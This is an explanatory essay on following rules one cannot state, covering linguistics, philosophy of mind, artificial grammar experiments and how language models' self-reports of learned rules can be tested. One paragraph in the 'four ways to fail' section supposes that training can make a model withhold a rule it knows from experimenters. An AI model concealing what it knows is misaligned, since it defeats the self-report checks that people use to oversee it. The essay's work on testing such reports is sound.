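# Following rules without being able to state them, in humans and in language models

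## What does it mean to follow a rule you cannot state?

People follow many rules that they cannot put into words. A native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to name the rule it breaks, and a cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how. Philosophers and psychologists call this tacit knowledge. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, when Arthur Reber had people learn made-up grammars from strings of letters. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may similarly sort examples by a rule and then, when asked how, describe a different rule or none. This matters in practice because several methods for checking what a model has learned depend on asking it.

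English adjective order is an everyday example. Speakers say "big red ball" and hardly ever "red big ball", but most of them could not tell you why. Scontras (2026), a linguist at the University of California, Irvine, finds the same preference in Tagalog and its mirror image in Arabic, where adjectives follow the noun and speakers prefer the equivalent of "box brown big". In all three languages, the colour adjective goes closer to the noun than the size adjective. Scontras favours an explanation that few speakers would come up with, which is that less subjective adjectives go closer to the noun. Two people can disagree about whether a box is big without either being wrong, but they will mostly agree on whether it is brown. *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* (Scontras, Degen and Goodman, 2019) summarises experiments that found subjectivity to be the best predictor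 of the English order.

Foreign students often learn adjective order from a list instead (opinion, then size, and so on down to material). Quartz's *How non-English speakers are taught this crazy English grammar rule* describes Hungarian students memorising the list from a textbook and thinking it through when they need it. The linguist Anne Curzan told Michigan Public (2016) that the order holds nearly 80% of the time. "Big bad wolf", for example, puts size before opinion. Leivada (2022), in *Determining the cognitive biases behind a viral linguistic universal*, tested 139 Greek speakers in Greek and found that they mostly accepted sentences with the "wrong" order and took no longer to judge them, though they accepted the usual order more often. So a "rule" in this field is often a regularity that predicts most of what people do.

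The claim that speakers cannot explain adjective order rests mostly on linguists' observations, but researchers have tested speakers on other parts of English grammar. In 1992 Green and Hecht gave people twelve sentences, each with one error underlined, and asked them to correct the error and write down the rule. *An Exploration of Explicit and Implicit Learning of Rules* (Ayliff, 2006) reports their results and repeats the test in South Africa. In the original study, fifty pupils at an English school corrected 96% of the errors and gave a correct rule 42% of the time. German university students, who had learned English in classrooms, corrected about as many errors (97%) but stated 85% of the rules. Ayliff's 27 native speakers corrected about 94% of the errors and stated 23% of the rules. None of the 27 could state the rule for forming negatives with "do", which requires "it doesn't take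 long" instead of "it takes not long". The markers accepted rules of thumb and muddled terminology, so strict marking does not explain the low scores.

### Fitting a rule, being caused by it, stating it

The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly, and is guided by the rule if the rule helps cause it. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies but is not guided by it, because it has not learned the law. Quine imagines two Danish schools that teach English using different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys and of native English speakers, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

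Quine then added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. This settles by definition whether a rule can guide someone who cannot state it, the question that experiments on humans and models try to answer. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that unstated rules do guide speakers, and Quine asked what evidence could show this. To keep the question open, we can distinguish behaviour that fits a rule, behaviour that the rule causes, and the ability to state the rule. Here, a rule causes behaviour if something inside the person or system encodes the rule and changing that thing would change the behaviour.

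What a person or a stone does often fits a rule that didn't cause it. Someone who always puts the shorter adjective first will say "big brown box" and "old wooden chair". Both phrases fit the textbook order for adjectives, but a different rule produced them.

A rule can also cause behaviour in someone who cannot state it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they picked the wrong ones.

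People can also state a rule without following it. Psychologists ask three-year-olds to sort cards by shape, then tell them to sort by colour instead. The children answer questions about the new rule correctly, but when handed a card, most of them go on sorting by shape.

A person can also state a rule that fits their behaviour without having found it by introspection. Anyone who has read the explanation of "big brown box" above can now state a rule that predicts much of their own speech, but they learned it from a linguist. A correct statement is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has introspected. We call a self-report faithful if it matches the behaviour it describes, and grounded if the same internal state produces both the report and the behaviour. The reader's new account of adjective order is fairly faithful but not grounded.

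### Knowing how and tacit knowledge

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) rejected the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then carrying it out, and denied that knowing how to do something reduces to knowing that something is the case. The main argument is a regress. If every intelligent act required someone first to consider a rule, then considering the rule, which people can also do well or badly, would require considering another rule, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle's example is a stupid chess player whose clever opponent teaches him every maxim of the game. He can recite them all but still plays stupidly, because he does not see which maxim applies or how to apply it. Ryle wrote that "Knowing a rule is knowing how", and that people show this knowledge by acting in accordance with the rule, not by reciting it. On this view, the native speaker who cannot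 explain adjective order is no less competent a speaker. Ryle did allow that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

Polanyi started from the same kind of example and put it differently: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to cycle. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. When we do something skilful, we attend to the whole (staying upright, recognising a friend) and rely on many details without attending to them. We know the details only through what they contribute to the whole, and we perform worse if we switch our attention to them. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his body and still cannot tell by what principles he balances, so Polanyi did not equate the tacit with the unconscious. He also thought that the details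 could sometimes be discovered. A motion study may identify some of them, and subjects could readily observe the shock syllables once somebody had pointed them out. In a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi and Ryle disagree about what the untold part is. Polanyi counted it as knowledge of particulars. Ryle dismissed talk of knowing rules "implicitly" as an evasion, because it still assumes that people consult a rule while admitting that nobody can find them doing so. One reply is that an unstated rule need not be consulted, since a mechanism could simply run, and the regress would stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* defends Ryle by objecting that such a mechanism leaves the success of the performance as mysterious as before. That seems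 too strong for cases where researchers can examine the mechanism, which they can partly do with language models. Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) recounts that in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view Ryle opposed, and that both sides have produced new theories since.

### How a language model comes to follow a rule

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To write an answer, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the program predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came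 next a little more likely. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model writes grammatical English, although nobody enters rules of grammar into it.

Experimenters can give such a model a new rule in two main ways. Suppose the rule is that sentences mentioning an animal get the label A and all others get B. With in-context learning, the experimenter puts some labelled sentences into the prompt (the text the model receives), followed by an unlabelled one, and the model continues the pattern by adding the missing label. The model's weights do not change, so the examples have no effect on a new prompt that leaves them out.

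In fine-tuning, the experimenter trains the model further on many labelled sentences, which changes its weights. The model can then label new sentences without any examples in its prompt. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, because the experimenter leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. Researchers can then detach the adapter to compare the same model with and without the rule.

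This difference affects what a correct statement of the rule can show. When the examples are in the prompt, a model can work out the rule by rereading them, as an outside reader could, whether or not it used that rule to label anything. After fine-tuning, the examples are no longer there, so a correct statement has to draw on the weights, unless the model guesses from general knowledge or infers the rule from labels it has just produced.

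### The test

Experiments on unstated rules, in people and in models, share a basic design. The experimenter first establishes from behaviour which rule the subject follows. This requires new cases, because a subject can repeat old ones from memory. Every English speaker gets "big bad wolf" right, for example, but perhaps only because they have heard it so often. The experimenter also needs cases where rival rules give different results. A speaker who says "big brown box" could be putting size before colour or short words before long ones. "Enormous brown box" distinguishes the two rules, because a speaker who went by length would say "brown enormous box".

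Then the experimenter asks for the rule. The subject either answers without being offered options (a free report) or picks from given answers (a forced choice).

The last step is to check whether the stated rule predicts the behaviour. Someone who has not seen the subject's answers, or another program, applies the stated rule to fresh cases, and the experimenter counts how often the results match the subject's answers. This count has to be compared with a baseline, because when there are two equally common answers, even an irrelevant rule will match about half the time. A subject has a gap between using and stating if its behaviour follows a rule reliably but its own statement predicts that behaviour poorly. If the subject followed a different rule from the one the experimenter had in mind, but one that gives nearly the same answers, and states that rule, the statement is a success and the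 experimenter was wrong about the rule.

By this standard, the grammar studies tested pupils only loosely. Green and Hecht's markers compared each answer with an accepted rule of English and did not try the pupils' rules on new sentences. Some of the 58% that failed might have predicted the pupils' corrections fairly well. The test also has a limit, as Quine's example of the Danish schoolboys shows. If two rules agree on every possible case, sorting or correcting cannot reveal which one a person is following, and a statement of either would pass. Passing shows that a report is faithful, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it is also grounded.

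### Four ways to fail

When a statement fails the test, the subject may have no access to the rule, because the process that produces the behaviour does not feed into the process that produces the report. Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they could not feel it. More time or a better vocabulary would hardly have helped them report the twitch.

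Another possibility is that the subject partly knows the rule but lacks the words for it. Polanyi notes that witnesses who could not describe a face picked out the eyes and chins that looked right from a British police file of 550 facial features. Ayliff (2006), in *Knowledge Sources in L2 Learning*, ran a similar test with grammar. A group of 60 students, 27 of them native speakers, corrected twenty sentences and wrote down the rules, then repeated the task with a list of 50 rules to choose from. With the list, the share of rules they got right rose from 24% to 51%, while their accuracy on the corrections stayed at 93 to 94%. Blind guessing would score about 2% on the rules, so the students recognised many that they had not written, though they still missed about half. Ayliff suggests that they may have lacked the grammatical terms. But the students always saw the list second, after working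 through the same sentences, and a student who knows the right correction can search a list for a rule that fits it. Some of the gain may therefore come from fresh reasoning rather than from knowledge they already had.

The subject may also give a wrong account, like the people who named the wrong syllables. Psychologists call an account confabulation if it is sincere and plausible but does not come from the real cause of the behaviour. Confabulation often goes together with lack of access, because someone who cannot find the real reason supplies another when an experimenter is waiting for an answer. This is worse than no answer for anyone relying on it, because a confident false rule looks just like a confident true one until somebody checks it against new cases.

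Finally, the subject may be able to state the rule but not do so. A poker player who knows exactly when she bluffs will not tell the table. With people, an experimenter can encourage disclosure by promising anonymity or paying for accurate answers. It is less clear what unwillingness means for a language model, but training can make a model withhold an answer that it would give in another setting. If the model states the rule when the experimenter changes the prompt or the apparent consequences of answering, that is a sign that it was withholding the rule before. If it never states the rule, it may be concealing it consistently or may have no access to it, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

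## In what sense do speakers know the grammar they cannot state?

When Quine asked how unstated rules could guide anyone, he had the linguist Noam Chomsky in mind. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) claimed that every speaker has "mastered and internalized" a generative grammar. This is a finite system of rules that assigns a structure to every sentence of the language and leaves nothing for an intelligent reader to fill in. He did not think speakers are aware of these rules, or even that they can become aware of them. He thought the linguist's job is to describe "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge".

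In one example, Chomsky took two sentences that look alike, "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave", and put their verbs into longer sentences to bring out a difference.

| Sentence | Structure that Chomsky assigns |
|---|---|
| I persuaded a specialist to examine John | I – persuaded – a specialist – [a specialist will examine John] |
| I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist | I – persuaded – John – [a specialist will examine John] |
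| I expected a specialist to examine John | I – expected – [a specialist will examine John] |
| I expected John to be examined by a specialist | I – expected – [a specialist will examine John] |

"I expected a specialist to examine John" and "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" are true in the same circumstances. If we replace "expected" with "persuaded", they are not, because I persuaded the specialist in the first sentence and John in the second. Chomsky's explanation is that "persuade" combines with a person and an embedded sentence, while "expect" combines with an embedded sentence alone. The passive rule applies inside the embedded sentence, where it turns "a specialist will examine John" into "John will be examined by a specialist" without changing who does what. Since "expect" has no object outside the embedded sentence, the whole sentence keeps its meaning. The same analysis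 predicts that we can say "I persuaded John that it was late" but not "I expected John that it was late".

English speakers get all of this right, but hardly any of them could explain it. Chomsky could find no English grammar that mentioned the difference, and his own earlier sketches had missed it too. He thought well-chosen examples could make speakers aware of some of what they know. Few people notice that "I had a book stolen" has three meanings, but they see it once someone supplies the contexts (a thief took my book, I hired a thief to take one, I had almost succeeded in stealing one). They then recognize the three meanings, but not the rules that produce them.

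### Is it knowledge?

Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, did not object to writing grammars but denied that they describe anything speakers know. He meant knowing that something is the case, and granted that speakers know how to speak. He considered three kinds of knowledge that Chomsky might be attributing to speakers: principles common to all languages, the rules of their own language, and facts about particular sentences, such as that "Flying planes can be dangerous" is ambiguous.

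Stich used the same argument against the claim that speakers know the principles and the claim that they know the rules. Someone who knows a fact has usually thought of it at some point, will assert it if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Speakers need not meet any of these conditions for the rules of a generative grammar, and some competent speakers could never understand the rules. Stich then asked what we would lose by dropping the word "know". We can use a theory of projectiles to describe a cannonball's path without saying that the cannonball knows the theory.

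The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that people who hear an accurate rule of grammar often recognise it "from the inside", much as a patient in psychoanalysis comes to recognise a repressed belief. Stich replied that nobody has this experience with the rules of a modern grammar. Speakers have to work out what the rules predict and compare the results with their own judgements, as a linguist does. Some readers may have felt slight recognition at the idea that we persuade people but expect events, but that feeling is weak evidence because a wrong rule can also feel right.

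Facts about particular sentences are a harder case for Stich, since speakers do give correct verdicts on them. He imagined a Bedouin who always turns the right way at a dry riverbed but has never heard of compass points. We would hesitate to say he knows that he must turn 30 degrees north by northwest, though he knows that he must turn *this* way. Similarly, a speaker without the concept of grammaticality can know that one string of words is like some others. Stich accepted this, but argued that speakers usually acquire such knowledge only when they hear the sentence, as we learn the taste of a drink by tasting it. In his view, a child learning a language acquires a capacity to form these beliefs. He pointed out that we can ask people for their evidence for a long-standing belief, whereas someone who says a sentence sounds wrong has none to give, like someone who says something looks yellow.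 Stich admitted that his conviction on this point "far outruns" his arguments.

The comparison with the cannonball misses that a speaker learned English and may lose it after a stroke, whereas a cannonball never learned the laws of motion and cannot forget them. Something inside the speaker must therefore have changed, and Stich implicitly accepts this when he speaks of an acquired capacity. If so, he and Chomsky disagree largely about what to call that capacity. Whether it contains anything that corresponds to the rules of a grammar is a separate question.

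### Many rules fit the same behaviour

Quine objected that, as with the two Danish schools, it may be impossible to answer that question from behaviour. For example, one grammar builds the phrase "this old table" by joining "old" to "table" and then adding "this". Another joins "this" to "old" and then adds "table", but allows exactly the same phrases. Quine accepted that saying one of them guides speakers could still make sense if linguists tied the claim to something else speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and not others.

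English offers roughly this sort of evidence. In "Ann bought this old table and Bob bought that one", the word "one" can stand for "old table", which suggests that speakers treat those two words as a unit. The grammar that joins "old" and "table" before adding "this" already has that unit. A defender of the other grammar could add a special rule for "one", and the two would again agree on everything. Chomsky thought linguists should decide such cases by looking for facts that one theory explains and its rival can describe only with ad hoc rules. That is a sensible way to choose between theories, but it doesn't by itself show that the tidier grammar is the one in the speaker's head.

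Saul Kripke drew a related argument from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", an invented rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's imagined sceptic claims that nothing about the person's past answers, thoughts or dispositions determines that they meant addition. Unlike Quine's grammars, these two rules give different answers in some cases, so an experimenter could ask for 68 plus 57. But there will always be another rival that differs from addition at some larger number nobody has tried. Kripke also denied that facts about what the person *would* say could show which rule they meant, because people are disposed to make mistakes and a rule is supposed to determine what they *should* say. Experimenters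 who only want to predict behaviour can ignore the question of what the person should say, and can use unusual test inputs to rule out the likelier rivals.

### A language of 100 sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell apart two theories that agree on every sentence. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out the example and criticises it. Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c, ...) and ten predicates (F, G, H, ...). Each sentence is one predicate followed by one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

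We can describe what these sentences mean in two ways. The first theory is a list of 100 axioms, or starting statements, one for each sentence. The second theory is compositional, which means that it works out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. It has 21 axioms:

- ten that give the bearer of each name, for example: "a" denotes John;
- ten that give the condition for each predicate, for example: "F" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald;
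- one that combines them: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name denotes.

These imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which the first theory lists directly. The theories agree on all 100 sentences, so asking speakers what the sentences mean cannot distinguish between them.

Evans explained tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition. Roughly, someone tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if, on hearing "a" with any predicate they understand, they judge that the sentence is true if and only if John fits that predicate. This disposition alone is not enough, because a speaker who had memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences would make the same judgements. Evans therefore required each disposition to be an actual state of the speaker that causes the judgements. A speaker who memorised the meanings has 100 such states, one for each sentence,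 while a speaker who matches the compositional theory has 20, one for each word. Two of these 20 states help cause the speaker's understanding of any given sentence, and each state helps cause the understanding of ten sentences.

These speakers should learn differently. Suppose we teach each of them ten sentences that together use every name and every predicate once. The speaker with a list now understands only those ten, while the speaker with a state for each word can work out the other ninety without hearing them, if they can tell names from predicates.

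The two speakers should also forget differently. If the state for "a" fails, the second speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once. If the state for "F" fails too, the loss rises to 19, because "Fa" belongs to both sets of ten. The speaker with a list could lose "Fa" and still understand every other sentence about John or baldness. One patient losing all ten sentences about John would prove little, since an injury might happen to destroy ten neighbouring entries in a list. But if patient after patient lost all the sentences containing a particular word, it would be hard to argue that they had relied on lists.

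Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant but doubted that they would favour the compositional theory. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence containing "a". That covers the same facts without saying that anything in the speaker has to do with "a" denoting John.

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into an explicit claim about causes. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman (2020) summarises his view as saying that tacit knowledge of a theory is a causal structure in the speaker that mirrors how the theory derives its results. Wherever two derivations share an axiom, the speaker's two judgements should share a cause. For example, "Fa" and "Ga" both depend on the axiom for "a", so one state should help to produce both judgements. Wright's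 amended list then looks more like another description of the same speaker than a rival account. It also seems fair to say that a state carries the information that "a" denotes John if it makes the speaker understand ten different sentences as being about John, though Wright might want more than this before calling it meaning.

Wright noticed that Evans counted 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms, and Davies's version also makes sense of this oddity. Evans's dispositions already include putting words together, so the combining axiom has no disposition of its own. On a causal account, it could have its own state. If that state failed, the speaker would no longer understand any of the 100 sentences but could still say who "a" refers to.

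### Competence without represented rules

Michael Devitt, in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), argued that speakers need not represent the rules of their language. He held that linguists study the sentences speakers produce, not the speakers' minds, much as we can study horseshoes without studying the blacksmith. In his view, a speaker's competence has to "respect" the rules, meaning that the speaker's internal processes must produce and handle sentences that obey them, but a competent speaker could be "totally ignorant" of the language. Similarly, the gears of a mechanical adding machine give correct sums although no part of the machine contains a statement of how to add.

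Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, replied that Devitt was attacking a view Chomsky did not hold. Smith agreed that speakers have no propositional knowledge of the rules. A linguist's grammar models something in the speaker, but the speaker need not store it in the form the linguist writes. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, makes much the same complaint, but also quotes Devitt as taking "no firm stand" on what Chomsky meant. Devitt mainly wanted to know whether any view of this kind is true, so correcting his reading of Chomsky does not answer him.

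Smith's better argument is that Devitt never explains how a mind respects the rules. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" differ by one word, but in the first someone else pleases John, and in the second John pleases someone else. The sounds do not mark this difference, so Smith concluded that the listener's mind must supply the structure. Smith thought the horseshoe comparison fails for the same reason, because anyone can find a horseshoe, but a person who does not know the language hears only noise.

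This seems right about structures, but it does not settle the question about rules. Smith says as much, describing speakers' representations as "not of rules" but of the structures that rules determine. A listener might represent John as the one whom somebody pleases without representing any general rule that leads to this result. The rule might be built into the process, as addition is built into the adding machine. It could still cause the behaviour, because altering the process would alter the judgements. Other parts of the mind could perhaps read a rule that is stored as a representation, but if the rule is only built into a process, the speaker may have to work it out from what the process produces before stating it.

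### Knowledge that reason can reach

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of axioms was belief, because beliefs combine with other beliefs and with whatever the person wants. A person who believes that a food is poisonous could avoid it, warn the family, slip some to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. We might say that a rat believes the same thing when it avoids a food that once made it ill, but this "belief" only keeps the rat away from the food. Evans compared tacit knowledge of an axiom to the rat's state because it only helps the speaker use and understand sentences.

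Some philosophers therefore divide unstated knowledge into two kinds. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, calls such knowledge implicit if it is a genuine attitude to a proposition, like a belief, even though its holder may be unable to express it. Weiss uses "tacit" only for states that carry information but are not such attitudes. (Polanyi's broader sense of "tacit" covers both.) Waights Hickman argues that much of our knowledge of meaning is implicit, because we can reason with it. In one example, David wants to arrange to buy a present for Jane, who is sitting at the same table and speaks no Spanish. He tells his bilingual friend that they should look for a "regalo". David is using the fact that "regalo" means gift, together with his beliefs about who knows Spanish and his wish to keep the present secret.

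David could easily say what "regalo" means, so this example does not show that people reason with knowledge they cannot state. The sentence "Young boys and girls like cats" comes closer. It may or may not imply that the girls are young, and speakers can add a pause to make clear which they mean. They are using a fact about structure that most of them could not describe in general terms. Waights Hickman also borrows from Wright the imaginary case of children who learn to play chess well before they can speak. They respond sensibly to positions they have never seen and stop anyone who makes an illegal move. It would be strange to deny that these children know the rules.

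None of this shows that speakers can reason with the rule behind "persuade" and "expect". Waights Hickman's argument is about meaning, not syntax, and allows that some knowledge may be unavailable to reasoning. But it suggests testing whether people can break a rule on purpose, catch others breaking it or use it to mislead someone. If they can, they have more access to the rule than their failure to state it would suggest.

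### What would show that a rule guides behaviour?

To test whether Chomsky's analysis guides speakers or they have memorised how each verb behaves, we could invent a verb, "to blick", and teach it with one sentence: "I blicked John that it was late." If the analysis guides speakers, they should judge, without more teaching, that blicking a specialist to examine John is different from blicking John to be examined by a specialist. Speakers who had memorised verbs one at a time would have no basis for this judgement. If speakers passed, we would want to test them on more invented verbs, because they might have treated "blick" as a synonym for "tell" and copied its behaviour.

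Evans's point about loss gives another test. If one state underlies the distinction for "persuade", "convince" and every similar verb, damage to it should affect them all. If a patient lost the distinction for "persuade" alone, that would suggest the verbs have separate entries.

The most direct test of whether an internal state underlies a rule is to change that state. The judgements the rule covers should then change as the rule predicts, and other judgements should stay the same. The effect has to be this specific because alcohol also changes how people handle sentences, without showing which rules they follow. Researchers can change the states inside a language model themselves, but with people they mostly have to wait for injuries or infer the states from patterns of learning. Even a successful intervention would not fully answer Quine, since two rules might depend on the same state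 and predict the same changes.

None of these tests involves asking the speaker to state the rule. A speaker who gave a wrong rule would still be following the one the tests had found.

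## How much of a learned artificial grammar can people put into words?

Linguists disagree about the rules of English, so they cannot say exactly how much of a rule a speaker leaves out when trying to explain it. Psychologists avoid this problem by using an artificial grammar, a made-up set of rules that generates strings of letters. The experimenter knows every rule, and participants cannot have learned any of them before the experiment.

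### A grammar with five letters

The standard experiments use a finite-state grammar, which we can picture as a map of numbered points joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with a letter. To make a string, we start at point 1, follow any arrow, write down its letter and continue from the point it leads to. We may stop only at certain points. The table gives a grammar that Arthur Reber and Rhianon Allen used in 1978 and that several later teams borrowed.

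| Point | Letters available and where they lead | May the string stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M to 2, V to 3 | No |
| 2 | T back to 2, V to 4 | No |
| 3 | X to 2 or to 5 | No |
| 4 | R to 3, T to 6 | Yes |
| 5 | R back to 5, M to 6 | Yes |
| 6 | None | Yes |

To make MTTV, we take M to point 2, go round the T loop twice, take V to point 4 and stop. VXVRXVT follows a longer route through points 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4 and 6. MXVT is ungrammatical because M leads to point 2, where no X is available. VXRT fails at its last letter. After V and X we could be at point 2 or point 5, but only point 5 has an R, which leads back to point 5, where no T is available. TTVT is ungrammatical because no grammatical string starts with T, although every pair of adjacent letters in it occurs in grammatical strings.

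A finite-state grammar has a fixed number of points, and only the current point determines what may come next. Someone who has written MTV is at point 4 and has the same options as someone who has written VXVRXV. The loops allow strings of any length, so experimenters set a limit. The five letters can form 19,500 strings of three to six letters, and this grammar allows 41 of them.

### Reber's experiment

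In 1958 the psychologist George Miller showed that people remember strings from a grammar more easily than random ones. Miller thought learners noticed what the strings had in common and used it to group them in memory. Reber doubted this, because people who had done so should be able to describe their strategy in detail.

In his 1967 study, Reber asked people to memorise letter strings from a finite-state grammar, without mentioning any rules, to discourage them from analysing the strings. He then told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed those rules. They did better than chance. They said they had used strategies, but they could not state the rules.

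Reber called this implicit learning. Perruchet (2008) reports in the review *Implicit Learning* that a vast number of later experiments have confirmed the basic result. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) report in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* that people usually sort about 65% of the strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

In a 1989 review, Reber defended two claims about what people had learned. The first was that the knowledge is abstract, meaning that people learn the structure of the grammar, not just the strings they saw. In a 1969 experiment, he had replaced the letters between learning and testing, so that every M might become a C, and people still sorted the strings better than chance. Perruchet and others later argued that people mostly learn which letters tend to go together. Reber's second claim was that a considerable part of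 the knowledge is probably unavailable to consciousness.

People's failure to state the grammar is poor evidence for this second claim, because someone who sorts only 65% of strings correctly has not learned the whole grammar. A better test is whether the rules people do state are enough to sort 65% of the strings correctly.

### Reading the reports

Reber often asked people how they had sorted the strings, and he and Allen concluded that people could describe some of what they knew but not all of it. Dienes and colleagues object that Reber rarely analysed the reported rules in detail. Those rules might have predicted people's accuracy well if someone had applied them to the test strings.

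In 1977 Reber and Selma Lewis compared some reports with behaviour and described people who contradicted themselves. A person would say that a certain letter was acceptable in a certain position, but would correctly reject a string whose only fault was that letter in that position. Suppose someone says that X can come second, which is true of strings starting with V, and then rejects MXVT. They seem to know something they haven't told us, unless they also said that M is always followed by T or V. In that case a rule they stated excludes MXVT, and there is no contradiction. To tell whether people know more than they have said, we have to apply all of each person's rules together.

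### Giving the instructions to someone else

In a study by Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989), subjects practised for weeks, sorting strings for 600 trials and finding out after each one whether they were right. After every ten trials, the experimenters asked them for complete instructions on how to do the task. Untrained partners then sorted strings by following a transcript of these instructions.

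Dienes and colleagues recount that the partners always did substantially worse than the trained subjects who had given them instructions. But when the trained subjects improved with practice, their partners improved too, so the trained subjects were learning things they could pass on.

This is stronger evidence than a single interview at the end of an experiment. The experimenters asked for instructions after every ten trials, so the subjects had little time to forget how they were sorting the strings. The subjects also knew the question was coming and could look for rules to answer it.

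The difference between the two groups is still an imperfect measure of what the subjects left unsaid. Partners can misapply good instructions, which makes the instructions look worse than they are. In another 1989 study, William Stanley, Mathews and colleagues gave participants a rule that would have let them control a changing system almost perfectly, but the participants reached only 60%. Instructions can also look better than they are. If they contain examples of good strings, or parts of them, partners may learn from these examples as the original subjects did, without anyone having stated a rule.

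### Applying the rules mechanically

Dienes and colleagues therefore applied the stated rules to the strings themselves instead of using partners. They told 40 volunteers that the study was a simple memory experiment. One group saw 20 grammatical strings in black, for five seconds each, six times. Another group also saw 20 ungrammatical strings in red. The experimenters then revealed that the black strings followed rules, and everyone twice sorted a set of 50 strings, 25 of them grammatical.

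The volunteers then gave a free report. The experimenters asked them how they had decided, what strategies they had used and what rules they thought the strings followed, and urged them to mention even rules they were unsure of. Afterwards, the experimenters went through the test strings one by one and recorded what each person's rules implied. If none of the rules applied to a string, they counted it as half right, since the person would have had to guess. They left out statements too vague to apply, such as advice to sound out the string and see whether it made a word. Three judges independently scored the reports of 20 volunteers and agreed closely.

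Last, the volunteers took a forced-choice test on which letters may come next. The experimenter showed them the beginning of a string, zero to five letters long, and asked whether M, V, X, R and T, in turn, could follow. After MV, for example, only R and T can follow. The volunteers also rated their confidence in each answer.

| Measure (guessing gives about 50%) | Saw only grammatical strings | Saw both kinds |
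|---|---|---|
| Strings sorted correctly | 65% | 60% |
| Next-letter questions answered correctly | 64% | 60% |
| Sorting accuracy predicted from next-letter answers | 63% | 59% |
| Sorting accuracy predicted from freely reported rules | 55% | 52% |

People who had seen only grammatical strings scored 15 percentage points above chance, and the rules they stated account for five of those points. People who had seen both grammatical and ungrammatical strings scored ten points above chance, and their stated rules account for two. By this measure, people could put into words between a fifth and a third of what they had learned.

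The figures depend partly on how the experimenters counted strings that no rule covered. Suppose someone's only rule is that strings never start with T, R or X. Eight of the 50 test strings do, and all eight are ungrammatical, so the rule classifies them correctly. The other 42 count as guesses, worth half a point each, which brings the total to 29 out of 50, or 58%. This one rule would have scored higher than the average volunteer's full report. If we assume instead that the person accepts every string that doesn't break the rule, the score rises to 33 out of 50, or 66%, which is about as good as the volunteers' actual sorting. But the volunteers knew that only half the strings were grammatical, so they are unlikely to have accepted 42 out of 50. Counting the uncovered strings as guesses therefore seems reasonable.

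The volunteers got 68% of the answers right when the experimenters asked them which letters could start a string. Someone who knew the rule would have got them all right, so most of the volunteers probably did not know it well enough to report it.

Memory for particular strings could explain some of the sorting. Five of the 25 grammatical test strings had already appeared in the memory task. A volunteer who recognised all five and guessed the rest would score 55%, but the group that saw only grammatical strings scored 65%. The group that saw both kinds had also seen five of the ungrammatical test strings, and perfect memory for all ten would give 60%, exactly what they scored. They are unlikely to have remembered so well, because they complained of mixing up which strings had been black and which red. Still, the result for the group that saw only grammatical strings is safer to rely on.

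Like the markers in the English grammar studies, Dienes and colleagues judged the stated rules by whether they were right, not by whether they matched what the person did. Someone who accurately described a wrong rule they were following would therefore have lost marks. The volunteers did seem to follow some wrong rules, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. They got a little over 20% of the strings wrong both times and about 15% wrong only the first time, but these figures should have been about equal if they had erred only when guessing. Even so, people who sorted by their stated rules and otherwise guessed would have averaged 55%, not 65%, so something they did not report must have helped them.

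### Asking about one letter at a time

The volunteers did much better on the next-letter test than in free report. Six people who had not seen any strings scored 50% on the test, so the volunteers' scores of 64% and 60% came from what they had learned. The volunteers beat chance at every position in the string.

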